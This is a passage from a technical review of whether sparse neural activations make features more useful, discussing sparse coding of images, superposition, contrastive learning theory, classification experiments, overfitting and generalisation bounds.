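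The argument from economy assumes that impulses are the scarce resource, which is hard to apply to artificial networks. The standard training objective for a classifier doesn't penalize firing, and the number of units is fixed in advance. On that basis, a unit that fires on half of the images makes better use of its place in the layer than one that fires rarely.

In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow gave up part of his earlier hypothesis about the brain. Humans have about 2 million optic nerve fibres but probably about a billion neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, so the brain doesn't seem to compress visual information into fewer cells. Compression would also produce dense firing, with many neurons active at once and each firing often. Barlow still favoured codes in which few neurons are active at once, because each firing then signals a specific event. But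 he now held that the best way to code information depends on how it is used.

### Learning a sparse code for photographs

A well-known experiment asked what a sparse code for natural images would look like. Some neurons in V1, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a preference for sparse codes could explain these cells. They described each small patch of a photograph, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φ, with weights a, and searched for the patterns and weights that minimised

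Σ (I − Σ aφ)² + λ Σ S(a/σ).

The first term is the pixel-by-pixel error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalises activity spread over many weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. One version of S was log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, S sums to 2 ln 2 = 1.39 for two weights of 1, but is only ln 3 = 1.10 for a single weight of √2, which has the same sum of squares.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs of the American Northwest. Most patterns became small edges at various places, angles and scales, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. The weights also became more concentrated near zero. Their kurtosis, which is high when most values are tiny and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20 during training.

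The experiment is based on the conjecture that a few descriptors out of a large set can represent any natural image. The results support it for edges in landscape patches. They are weaker evidence that the patterns are useful, because the objective rewards rebuilding the patch and contains no task. Sparse weights alone don't show usefulness either. The weights already had a kurtosis of 7 when the patterns were random, because the penalty pushes weights towards zero whatever the patterns are. Olshausen and Field left open whether similar principles could explain later stages of vision, which are closer to recognising objects.

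Brain recordings give mixed support. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, found very sparse responses to natural images in awake monkeys. But *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* cites reports of dense activity in the cortex, and of sparse and dense activity mixed together. It also notes that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse a sparse code should be. Changes in sparseness are hard to interpret too, because activity can become less sparse as a model learns, even when its objective rewards sparseness, as *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* showed.

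### Sparse codes can be easier to read

A later stage has to extract an answer from what a layer represents. *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) lists easier readout among the possible advantages of sparse codes, along with larger memory capacity and lower energy use.

Suppose a layer has two on/off units, and the task is to tell whether exactly one of them is on. A linear classifier must output "no" when both units are off, so its threshold can't be below zero. It must output "yes" when either unit is on alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, and the classifier wrongly outputs "yes" when both units are on.

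Expanding the layer to four units, one for each combination of on and off, solves the problem. If the combinations are equally common, each new unit fires on 25% of inputs, whereas the old ones fired on 50%. A linear classifier now only needs positive weights on the two units for "first alone" and "second alone". With the expanded layer, it can represent all 16 ways of assigning "yes" and "no" to the four combinations, compared with 14 for the original layer.

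This expansion greatly increases the number of units. Ten on/off units have 1,024 combinations, so giving each combination its own unit takes 1,024 units. Barlow's 2001 paper gives a similar estimate for counting how often each of R different inputs occurs. In a simple model, reliable counts took about R units, although log₂ R units would be enough to tell the inputs apart.

Using a few active units per input is a compromise that requires fewer units than giving each input its own. The mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in learning about odours, has about 2,000 Kenyon cells. With one cell per odour, these could represent about 2,000 odours, while pairs of cells could represent almost 2 million. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* notes that a fly with one cell per odour would also miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond.

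The same article describes a second drawback: a fly needs to treat slightly different mixtures as the same odour, and overlapping codes help it do so. The small layer from before shows the effect. Suppose the task is to tell whether the first unit is on, and the training examples leave out the case where both units are on. With the original two units, the only linear function that fits the three examples exactly has a weight of 1 on the first unit and 0 on the second, and it also gives the right answer for the missing case. In the expanded layer, the unit for "both on" never fires during training, so the examples don't determine its weight.

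A code's sparsity affects which inputs produce similar responses in a later stage. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* modelled the locust's sense of smell, in which 800 neurons feed 50,000 Kenyon cells. In the larger population, similar input patterns became even more similar and dissimilar ones became more different. The Kenyon cells' firing threshold, which also determines how rarely they fire, set the boundary between the two effects.

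The argument from readout is sound for layers that grow, but it depends mostly on the added units. Ten units can form 252 patterns if exactly five are on, but only ten if exactly one is on. Making a layer sparser without adding units can therefore reduce how many inputs it can distinguish. Experiments that impose sparsity on networks test whether this matters in practice.

The argument also concerns a whole code, so it gives little reason to value one rarely firing unit over another. A unit with random weights and a high threshold also fires rarely. *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity* cites a result by Babadi and Sompolinsky that sparse, expanded codes greatly reduce noise if the connections follow the structure of the stimuli. Firing rates don't show whether this condition holds, because it concerns what the units respond to.

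### Sparse signal in dense noise

A theory of contrastive learning, a way to train networks without labels, links sparsity to usefulness more directly. Researchers make two altered copies of each image, using changes called augmentations, such as cropping the image or changing its colours. They train the network to give similar activations to copies of the same image and dissimilar activations to different images.

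Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed this procedure for artificial data of the form

x = Mz + ξ.

Here z is a list of d entries, each −1, 0 or 1, and almost all are 0 for any one image. Each column of M is the pixel pattern for one entry, so Mz adds up the few patterns present in the image. The term ξ is random noise in every pixel. Wen and Li call the patterns in M sparse features and all directions at right angles to them spurious dense features.

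Noise can be much larger than a sparse feature. Suppose a feature changes each of an image's 10,000 pixels by 0.01 up or down. The change has a vector length (L2 norm) of 1, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a length of about 10. A unit whose weights match the feature's pattern can still detect it, because the feature adds 1 to the unit's weighted sum of the pixels, while the noise typically changes that sum by only about 0.1.

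But the feature is rare. If it occurs in one image in 200, its average squared contribution to that unit's sum is 0.005, half of the noise's 0.01. The noise is also different in every image, so it is ideal for telling images apart. Wen and Li proved that a network trained on two identical copies of each image learns to represent almost nothing but the noise. A linear classifier trained on its activations fails, no matter how many labelled images it gets.

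The augmentation randomly assigns each pixel to one of the two copies, doubles its value there, and sets it to zero in the other. Noise is independent across pixels, so the two copies contain unrelated noise. A sparse feature covers many pixels, so it appears in both copies. A unit tuned to the feature therefore responds similarly to both, while a unit tuned to noise does not.

Wen and Li proved that, with this augmentation, each unit learns to respond to a few sparse features and hardly at all to the noise. Every sparse feature also gets some units of its own. A linear classifier on these activations is then almost perfectly accurate with only slightly more than d labelled examples.

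The proof shows how a network can find the sparse features without labels, but Wen and Li assume that these features are the useful ones. They define each image's label as a weighted sum of the entries of z, or as the sign of that sum, with weights of similar size, so every sparse feature matters by definition and the noise never does. If the label depended on the noise instead, the images would be exactly the same, but a network that had learned to ignore the noise would be useless for predicting the label.

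The model also assumes that the dense signal is independent from pixel to pixel, but real dense signals often aren't. Suppose every image were also slightly brighter or darker than average. This brightness pattern would be dense because it would be present in all images, but it would survive the masking because both copies would contain it. The augmentation removes signals that the two copies don't share, whether those signals are rare or dense.

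In their experiments on real images, Wen and Li used a different augmentation, colour distortion. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found that its second to fifth layers fired more sparsely when the augmentations included colour distortion. Networks trained with labels fired sparsely with or without augmentation, and Wen and Li concluded that sparse signals are more important for tasks such as classification.

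The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. It shows that two kinds of training lead to sparse activations, but not that the rarely firing units do more for classification than the others. In another network, a Wide-ResNet, Wen and Li saw far more colour features after training with labels than after contrastive learning. If colour helped predict the labels there, removing colour features made the contrastive network sparser but discarded some useful signal. Wen and Li also consider the data model too simple for real images, whose features form hierarchies.

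### More features than units

Rare features have another advantage in a network with limited space because several of them can share the same units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this sharing, called superposition, in small artificial networks. Each network compressed a list of features into fewer dimensions and was trained to reconstruct the list, using a ReLU at the output.

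The experimenters gave each feature a sparsity S, the probability that it was absent from an input, and an importance, the weight of its errors in the training objective. When a feature was present, its strength was a random number between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. A network trained at 80% sparsity kept four, and one trained at 90% kept all five.

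The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why this works. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other. One option is for the network to store only the first feature and always guess the average for the second, which gives an average squared error of 0.031.

It can instead store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0, the stored number is 0.8, and the ReLU turns the second output's −0.8 into the correct 0. The method fails only when both features are present, which happens in 1% of inputs. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give a stored number of 0.5, so the outputs are 0.5 and 0, both off by 0.3. Over all inputs, the average squared error is 0.0033, about a ninth of the error from dropping the second feature. If both features were present in every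 input, storing both would give an error of 0.33, while dropping one would give only 0.083.

Now suppose errors on the second feature count only 5% as much as errors on the first. At the original density of 10%, sharing gives a loss of 0.00175 and dropping the second feature gives a loss of 0.00154, so dropping it is better. The feature is as rare as before, but less important. Elhage and colleagues varied density and importance across a grid and found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, letting it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

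Another experiment varied how often features occur while keeping their importance equal. Five such features, each present in 5% of inputs, fit into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. When one feature became more frequent, the others moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out, because errors on a rare feature add little to the total error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that dense or important features tend to get cleaner directions of their own, while a network can pack rare or unimportant ones together with less added error.

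Superposition explains how a network can represent many rare features, but it doesn't imply that a rare feature is more important than a common one. In the toy model, the experimenters set a feature's importance separately from its rarity.

Individual units can fire often even when the features they respond to are rare. A unit that fires whenever any of ten independent features is present, each in 5% of inputs, fires on 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of inputs. This is one motive for sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the separate features from units that mix them. Elhage and colleagues' toy model assumes that the features of the world are mostly absent, and they say it is very unclear which of its results carry over to real networks.

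### The same images with different labels

A unit's sparsity depends only on the images and its activations, but its importance for a task also depends on the labels. Suppose a unit in a frozen network fires on some images and not on others. If we label an image "yes" only when the unit fires, the unit predicts the label perfectly. If we instead label "yes" half of the images on which it fires and half of those on which it doesn't, the unit on its own doesn't help predict the label. Its lifetime density is the same in both cases, so no formula based on sparsity alone can rank features correctly for every task.

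The objection is weaker for a network that learns from the labels, because new labels would change its features and perhaps their sparsity. It also covers every possible labelling, but people would be interested in very few of them. Even ten images can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 1,024 ways, most of which correspond to nothing in the world.

Defenders of sparsity can reply that natural tasks tend to depend on rare, distinct causes. For example, a dog in a photograph changes many pixels together, most photographs contain no dog, and people often want to know whether there is one. Elhage and colleagues similarly observe that most positions in a photograph contain no curve or dog's head. Smell is another example. According to *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors*, food odours typically consist of 3 to 40 kinds of molecule, a tiny fraction of those that exist.

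Barlow gave a more precise version of this reply in a 1961 paper. He argued that a rat that runs a maze once a day should look for the clue to the correct turn among patterns that also occur roughly once a day, and can ignore patterns that are much more common or much rarer. On this view, a feature is promising when it occurs about as often as the event to predict.

This favours units that fire on about 1% of images in the task with 100 equally common classes, and on about half when the task is to tell indoor from outdoor photographs and both are equally common. Rarer firing isn't always better. A unit that fires on one image in 10,000 can cover at most 1% of the images in one of the 100 classes, even if it fires only on that class.

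The reply also holds only if the task is about an event. Barlow's counterexample was pupil control, which seems to depend on the average amount of light entering the eye. Every image has an average light level, and a code that reserves firing for unusual inputs tends to subtract it.

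## Does making activations sparser improve classification?

Researchers have tested the arguments for sparsity by varying how sparse a classifier's activations are and measuring its accuracy. Their results look contradictory, partly because "sparse" has several meanings. Sparse coding searches, for each image, for a few filters that together reconstruct it. Activations are sparse when few units fire on each input, whether or not those units could reconstruct it. Some theorists also call a network sparse when it has few distinct neurons in total, even if each fires often.

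### Sparse coding before deep networks

Around 2010, many image classifiers relied on sparse codes like those that Olshausen and Field had learned from landscape photographs. These codes are slow to compute because each new image requires a separate search. In *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (2011), Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit tested whether this search improves accuracy.

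Their classifier convolved a greyscale image with about 50 filters, separated the positive responses from the negative ones, pooled them over small neighbourhoods and passed the result to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. One version used the plain convolution. The other adjusted those responses to minimise an objective like Olshausen and Field's, which adds the error in rebuilding the image to λ times the sum of the responses' absolute values. A larger λ leaves fewer non-zero responses. Because both versions used the same filters, the experiment isolated the effect of making the responses sparse.

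Plain convolution did at least as well as the sparse version on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. This held for learned, handcrafted and random filters. Accuracy dropped sharply when λ was large. Rigamonti and colleagues then added noise to the CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy, with the share of non-zero responses in brackets.

| Noise added | Plain convolution | Moderately sparse | Very sparse |
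|---|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 69.4% (100%) | 67.1% (58%) | 54.4% (11%) |
| Strong random noise | 60.3% (100%) | 63.3% (55%) | 59.9% (17%) |
| One random line | 48.5% (100%) | 47.0% (51%) | 31.8% (9%) |
| One to three random lines | 35.2% (100%) | 33.5% (49%) | 15.1% (9%) |

Sparse coding improved classification only when the images had strong random noise. A few filters can't reconstruct noise that differs from pixel to pixel, so the search for a sparse code discards much of it. But a few filters can reconstruct a line, so when the images contained lines, the search used its few non-zero responses for the lines and represented the object poorly.

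The share of non-zeros did not determine accuracy either. Rigamonti and colleagues also tried matching pursuit, an algorithm that adds one filter response at a time. It gave much lower accuracy, even with equally many non-zeros and a similar error in rebuilding the image. They suggested that it picks up details specific to one image, which makes images of the same class look less alike.

These experiments made the responses sparse before pooling, but pooling made them dense again in every configuration, so the support vector machine never received a sparse input. The results show that sparse coding before pooling is unnecessary, but they don't test whether sparse codes are easier to classify.

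### Learning the filters and using them

Rigamonti and colleagues still concluded that sparsity matters while filters are learned, because filters learned with a sparsity penalty did better than random and handcrafted ones. The advantage over handcrafted filters was small. *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues, 2014) reported 67.2% accuracy for learned filters and 66.2% for a handcrafted set. Whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels, changed the handcrafted set's accuracy by more than ten points.

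Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated the two stages more thoroughly. They built dictionaries of 1,600 filters in several ways and combined each dictionary with several encoders, the procedures that turn an image patch into features. One encoder was sparse coding. Another, orthogonal matching pursuit, allowed at most one or at most ten non-zero responses per patch. The simplest was a soft threshold, which subtracts a constant α from each response and sets negative results to zero. It needs no search. (The encoders also kept negative responses, as separate features.)

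The table shows some of their cross-validation accuracies on CIFAR-10, with each fifth of the training images used in turn as test data.

| Source of the dictionary | Sparse coding | At most 1 non-zero | At most 10 non-zeros | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 65.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |
| Random image patches | 76.6% | 70.1% | 71.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 70.8% | 75.3% | 78.5% |
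| Matching pursuit, 1 non-zero | 78.7% | 71.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| Matching pursuit, 10 non-zeros | 79.0% | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.4% |

The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of dictionary. A dictionary of random patches from the training images, used with a soft-threshold encoder, reached 79.1% accuracy on the test set, compared with 78.8% when sparse coding was used for both the dictionary and the encoder. Encoders with a hard limit on the number of non-zeros did worst, and allowing ten non-zeros was always better than allowing one. Making the code sparser past some point therefore lost information that the classifier needed.

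Coates and Ng used 1,600 filters for patches of 108 numbers, whereas Rigamonti and colleagues used about 50 for larger patches. This may explain why they disagree about how much learning the filters matters. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, which have to cover the possible inputs with fewer filters.

Sparse coding had an advantage when labels were scarce. On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per class and a dictionary learned by sparse coding, the sparse encoder reached 72.6% accuracy and the soft threshold 67.7%. Adjusting the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 responses stayed non-zero raised the soft threshold's accuracy to 70.1%. On STL-10, another dataset with few labels, sparse coding reached 59.0% and the soft threshold 54.9%. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two encoders nearly disappeared as the number of labelled images grew.

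Sparse coding classified better than soft thresholding when labels were few, which fits Wen and Li's theory that a classifier needs few labelled examples once a network has isolated the sparse features. But soft thresholding also produces zeros, so both codes are sparse, and the comparison doesn't show how a dense code would have done.

### Redundant features benefit from a threshold

Coates and Ng needed some form of sparsity to do well, while Rigamonti and colleagues did not. The 2014 study tried to find out why. When its researchers set the threshold to zero in Coates and Ng's published code, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.18% to 75.80%. They then varied how the code extracted features. The next table compares no threshold with the best non-zero threshold they tried, a choice that slightly favours thresholding.

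| How the features were extracted | No threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping patches, 900 filters, greyscale | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Overlapping patches, 900 filters, colour | 75.3% | 77.5% |
| Separate patches, 900 filters, greyscale | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| Separate patches, 300 filters, colour | 56.6% | 58.2% |
| Overlapping patches, 25 filters, greyscale | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| Convolutional sparse coding filters, 25, greyscale | 61.6% | 61.5% |

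Rigamonti and colleagues attributed the difference to redundancy. Overlapping 6×6 patches that move by one pixel at a time cover most pixels 36 times, so many features repeat the same information. The three colour channels also resemble one another. A threshold can therefore remove weak responses while losing little information. Thresholding didn't help with separate greyscale patches, few filters or a convolutional code, where there was less repetition to remove.

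The threshold also helped on separate greyscale patches when the classifier had only 500 training images per class. With 900 filters, it raised accuracy from 32.5% to 35.8%. This agrees with the results of Coates and Ng for small labelled sets. In both cases, sparsity seems to guard against fitting too many features to too few examples.

Rigamonti and colleagues repeated the comparison on a different task, deciding for each pixel of a retinal scan whether it belongs to a blood vessel. Plain convolution again did better than sparse feature maps.

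### Rectifier networks with more and fewer zeros

In a deep network, all layers learn from the labels, so the rest of the network can adapt to sparse activations. Glorot and colleagues trained 200 deep ReLU networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an L1 penalty on the activations. Varying the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.01 produced networks with different shares of zero activations. Test error was similar for networks with between 70% and almost 85% zeros, and higher beyond that.

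This is one of the most direct tests of the question, since only the penalty and the random starting weights varied. Sparser networks were no more accurate, but accuracy did not fall until sparsity became extreme, which is useful for saving computation. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and the networks were fully connected rather than convolutional.

Glorot and colleagues also compared ReLU with two activation functions that don't produce exact zeros. Tanh maps each sum to a value between −1 and 1, and softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU. The table gives test error for networks trained only with labels, and the average share of zeros in the ReLU networks.

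| Dataset | ReLU | Tanh | Softplus | Zeros with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.43% | 1.57% | 1.77% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50.86% | 52.62% | 53.20% | 72.0% |
| NISTP (distorted characters) | 32.64% | 36.46% | 35.48% | 68.0% |
| NORB (toys on cluttered backgrounds) | 16.40% | 19.29% | 17.68% | 73.8% |

Without pretraining on unlabeled data, ReLU classified best on all four datasets, but its advantage may come from easier training rather than from the zero activations. A ReLU unit that fires passes the error signal back undiminished, while tanh weakens it. When the networks were first pretrained to rebuild their inputs, softplus beat ReLU on CIFAR-10 (49.52% error against 49.96%), and softplus and tanh were both slightly ahead of ReLU on MNIST.

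An experiment on NORB suggests that exact zeros matter little. Glorot and colleagues replaced softplus with log(1 + e^(αx))/α, which equals softplus at α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Error fell steadily from 17.68% at α = 1 to 16.54% at α = 6, and was 16.40% for ReLU. At α = 6, an input of −1 gives an output of 0.0004 rather than zero. The network therefore got nearly all of ReLU's improvement over softplus without exact zeros, although many of its outputs must have been very small.

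The more recent MaxViT-Tiny experiment by Shvetsov and colleagues, described earlier, is consistent with this. Replacing GELU with ReLU made most outputs exactly zero but did not improve accuracy.

### Does rising sparsity cause overfitting?

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images but gets worse on new ones. In *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Huesmann and colleagues argued that sparser networks overfit more, contrary to what many researchers expected. They measured sparsity with the perplexity-based score described earlier, which is computed from the filters' sums before ReLU and is high when a few sums are much larger than the rest.

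The main network had four convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer before the output. It was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, with a fixed learning rate and unaltered images. The test loss began to rise after the fourth pass through the data. The sparsity score rose at almost the same time, and in the second convolutional layer it jumped shortly before the loss rose. The deep networks VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Xception showed a similar pattern.

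Huesmann and colleagues then trained the same small network with different regularisers, which are methods meant to reduce overfitting, and repeated each run three times. The regularisers included their own penalty on the sparsity score, dropout (which silences random units during training), and L1 and L2 penalties (which discourage large weights). This L1 penalty applies to the weights, whereas Glorot and colleagues penalised activations.

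| Regulariser | Peak test accuracy | Sparsity score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on sparsity | 51.2% | Close to 0 from about pass 15 |
| Batch normalisation | 49.5% | Levelled off below 1 |
| Dropout | 40.3% | Close to 1 after pass 18, except in the first layer |
| None | 38.5% | Rose along with test error |
| L1 penalty on weights | 32.7% | Rose fastest, close to 1 in every layer |
| L2 penalty on weights | 28.7% | Rose slowly, starting before strong overfitting |

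Scores stayed lowest in the two most accurate networks, and the network with the sparsity penalty showed no overfitting in 300 passes. But dropout improved accuracy even though its scores ended up close to 1, and the L2 penalty postponed overfitting but gave the lowest accuracy. The L1 and L2 networks were less accurate than the one with no regulariser, so the penalties may have been too strong.

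Sparsity and test error rise together, but this does not show that one causes the other. Larger sums could drive both. They raise the sparsity score even if the same filters fire, and test error, as measured here, rises when the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, the error for that image is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If training then multiplies the sums and the probability drops to 0.0001, the error doubles to 9.2, although the network misclassifies the image both times.

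The penalty experiment is stronger evidence because it intervenes on the score. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean denser activations, because the network can lower its score either by spreading the response over more filters or by shrinking all of its sums towards zero. If the sums are tiny and half of them are negative, the score is close to 0, but half of the activations after ReLU are still zero. The penalty could therefore have worked by keeping the sums small, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the better network had denser activations.

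The comparison with batch normalisation is also uneven, because Huesmann and colleagues trained the network with the sparsity penalty for 300 passes through the training data and the others for 30. The batch-normalised network was not yet overfitting noticeably when its training ended, so longer training might have closed the 1.7-point gap.

An engineer could use the sparsity score to detect overfitting even if reducing the score didn't improve accuracy. Huesmann and colleagues built a faulty test set in which half the images came from the training set. The error on this set no longer gave a usable warning of overfitting, but the sparsity score still rose, because it is computed from activations rather than test errors.

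### Large learning rates and sparse features

Other research links sparser features to better accuracy. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far each training step moves the weights. People often start with a large one and reduce it later. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different step sizes and schedules. Test error ranged from 12% to 35%.

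During the phase with large steps, the training error stays roughly constant, yet a longer phase leads to better test accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted to know what improves during this phase. Each step uses only a small sample of the images, which adds random noise proportional to the remaining error. Large steps make the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the error landscape, which keeps the error, and therefore the noise, high.

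The noise acts on a weight only through images where changing that weight changes the output. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights w and one outgoing weight a. If the unit fires on an image, a small change in w changes the output in proportion to a times the input, but if it doesn't fire, the change has no effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured that the noise tends to shrink the output's sensitivity to the weights wherever the network doesn't need that sensitivity to fit the data. A unit can reduce its total sensitivity by firing on fewer training images, so activations would become sparse without an explicit penalty.

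Earlier research proved a similar effect for a much simpler model without ReLU, in which the noise drives unneeded weights to zero. For deep networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture the effect and support it with experiments. They count a feature vector as sparse when few unique features are active for an input, so several units that respond identically count as one. A layer with many duplicate units could therefore count as sparse even if most of its activations are non-zero.

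As with the rise of the sparsity score in CIFAR-100 networks, one change affected several things at once. The step size changed both accuracy and sparsity, and it may have improved accuracy for reasons other than sparsity. Varying only the sparsity while keeping the training procedure fixed would help separate these effects. Glorot and colleagues did nearly that on MNIST, and accuracy didn't improve.

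### Few neurons in total

The title of a 2022 paper by Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, seems to contradict Andriushchenko and colleagues, but the paper is about a different kind of sparsity. If a fully connected network's initial weights are large, they barely move during training, and the network in effect combines a huge set of random features. This is called lazy training. If the initial weights are small, the neurons move towards directions that suit the data, so the network learns features. The paper starts from the puzzling result that fully connected networks did better with lazy training on three standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10.

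Petrini and colleagues traced the problem to how many different neurons the trained network has. In feature learning, the neurons gather in a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples, while lazy training leaves them spread out in all directions.

A small example shows why making activations sparser can hurt. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle and the correct output is 1 everywhere. A ReLU neuron pointing in direction θ outputs max(0, cos(x − θ)) for a point at angle x. Four such neurons, pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, sum to exactly 1 at those four angles, so they fit four training examples there perfectly. At 45 degrees, two neurons output 0.71 each, so the sum is 1.41, or 41% too high. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the highest sum is only 8% above the lowest, and with neurons spread continuously around the circle, the sum is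 constant.

The same happens in more dimensions. For a smooth target on a sphere in five-dimensional space, Petrini and colleagues predicted that test error shrinks as n^−1.75 with feature learning and as n^−2.5 with lazy training, where n is the number of training examples. Ten times more data would then cut the error by a factor of about 56 with feature learning and 316 with lazy training. Their experiments agreed with these predictions. Feature learning does help if the target depends on only a few input variables, because the neurons can become insensitive to the others.

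An image classifier should be smooth because a slightly warped photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Petrini and colleagues compared how much a network's output changed when they warped images by about one pixel and when they added random noise of the same size. Lazily trained networks were less sensitive to the warping on all three datasets. This supports their explanation, but they didn't vary the number of distinct neurons while keeping everything else fixed.

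The result has little bearing on how often neurons fire, because the neurons in the model have no bias and each fires on exactly half of the sphere, however few neurons there are. Petrini and colleagues also limit their claim to networks without suitable built-in structure. Modern convolutional networks do better when they learn features, and they become more stable under warping as they train.

### Generalisation bounds

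Theorists have also asked whether sparse activations guarantee a small gap between training and test error. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) derives a bound on this gap for two-layer ReLU networks. Inactive neurons add nothing to the bound, and the paper suggests that sparsely activated networks should generalise better. *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (2023) extends the idea to deeper networks, on the grounds that each input activates only a sub-network.

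The difference between few active neurons and few neurons in total matters here too. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of s units, at most k of which fire on any input. It bounds how well such networks can fit random labels on m examples, because a family of networks that fits random labels poorly can't overfit much. It also conjectures a tighter bound, which *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves up to logarithmic factors.

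With limits on the weights held fixed, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of biases, the bounds grow as follows:

- s/√m for a network of s units with no limit on firing
- √(sk/m) if at most k of the s units fire on each input
- k/√m if the network has only k units

With 1,000 units and a million examples, the bound is 1 for dense activations and 0.1 when only 10 units are active per input. A network with 10 units in total would have a bound of 0.01. Li and colleagues proved that some dependence on the total width is unavoidable in the worst case, because different inputs can use different units, so all the units can help to fit random labels.

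They also found that the two kinds of sparsity nearly coincide when no unit has a bias. Without biases, a unit that is silent on an input x generally fires on −x. Each unit therefore fires on one of the two inputs, so if at most k units fire on any input, the network can have at most 2k working units. Sparse firing in a wide layer therefore needs biases that act as thresholds, at least when the limit of k has to hold for inputs in every direction.

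These bounds limit the gap between training and test error, but a small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A network whose units never fire has a negligible gap and classifies no better than chance. Li and colleagues also assume that no input activates more than k units, which is stricter than the averages people measure in trained networks. Like the argument from easier readout, the bounds concern a whole layer, so they don't distinguish any particular unit from the others.

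## Which units carry the class signal in a trained convolutional network?

Accuracy figures describe a whole layer, so they don't show whether its rarely firing units carry most of the class signal. Some researchers have instead looked inside trained layers for what separates classes. It could be which units fire, how strongly they fire, or which stay silent.

### Which units fire, and how strongly

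Reducing AlexNet's activations to 0 or 1 barely hurt performance overall, but it did more harm in some layers than in others. To compare layers, Agrawal and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set with about 5,000 training images. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 if, for every kind of object, the classifier ranks all the photographs that contain it above all those that don't.

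| Activations | conv-1 | conv-2 | conv-3 | conv-4 | conv-5 | fc-6 | fc-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.1 | 45.3 | 50.7 | 54.5 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
| Set to 0 or 1 | 17.7 | 43.0 | 47.2 | 51.5 | 60.8 | 71.5 | 73.7 |

In the fully connected layers, how strongly units fired added almost nothing. The convolutional layers lost between 2.3 and 7.4 points when every response above zero was set to 1. Conv-1 lost the most, perhaps because 87.5% of its responses are above zero and so became identical. Density doesn't explain the other losses, since conv-5 and fc-7 have similar densities (27.7% and 21.6%) but lost 4.8 and 0.4 points.

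For locating objects, where a filter activates matters much more than how strongly. Setting conv-5 activations to 0 or 1 lowered the detection score from 47.6 to 45.7, while keeping only each filter's largest value, without its position, lowered it to 25.4.

Zero is a natural cut-off only where many activations are exactly zero. In ResNet-50, more than 90% of the values are non-zero after average pooling, so an on/off pattern with a cut-off at zero would distinguish few images. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a different cut-off for each image, setting the lowest 65% of its 2,048 pooled values to zero and giving the remaining 700 or so the same value, chosen to keep the total unchanged. Without retraining, the network's final layer classified ImageNet photographs almost as accurately as before. So the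 final layer depends mainly on which units respond most strongly to an image, even though nearly all respond a little.

The on/off pattern can also be used to classify images without a trained classifier. A nearest-neighbour method finds the training images whose patterns differ from the new image's in the fewest units, and picks the most common label among them. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracies between 98.6% and 99.5% for this method, using patterns from five convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits.

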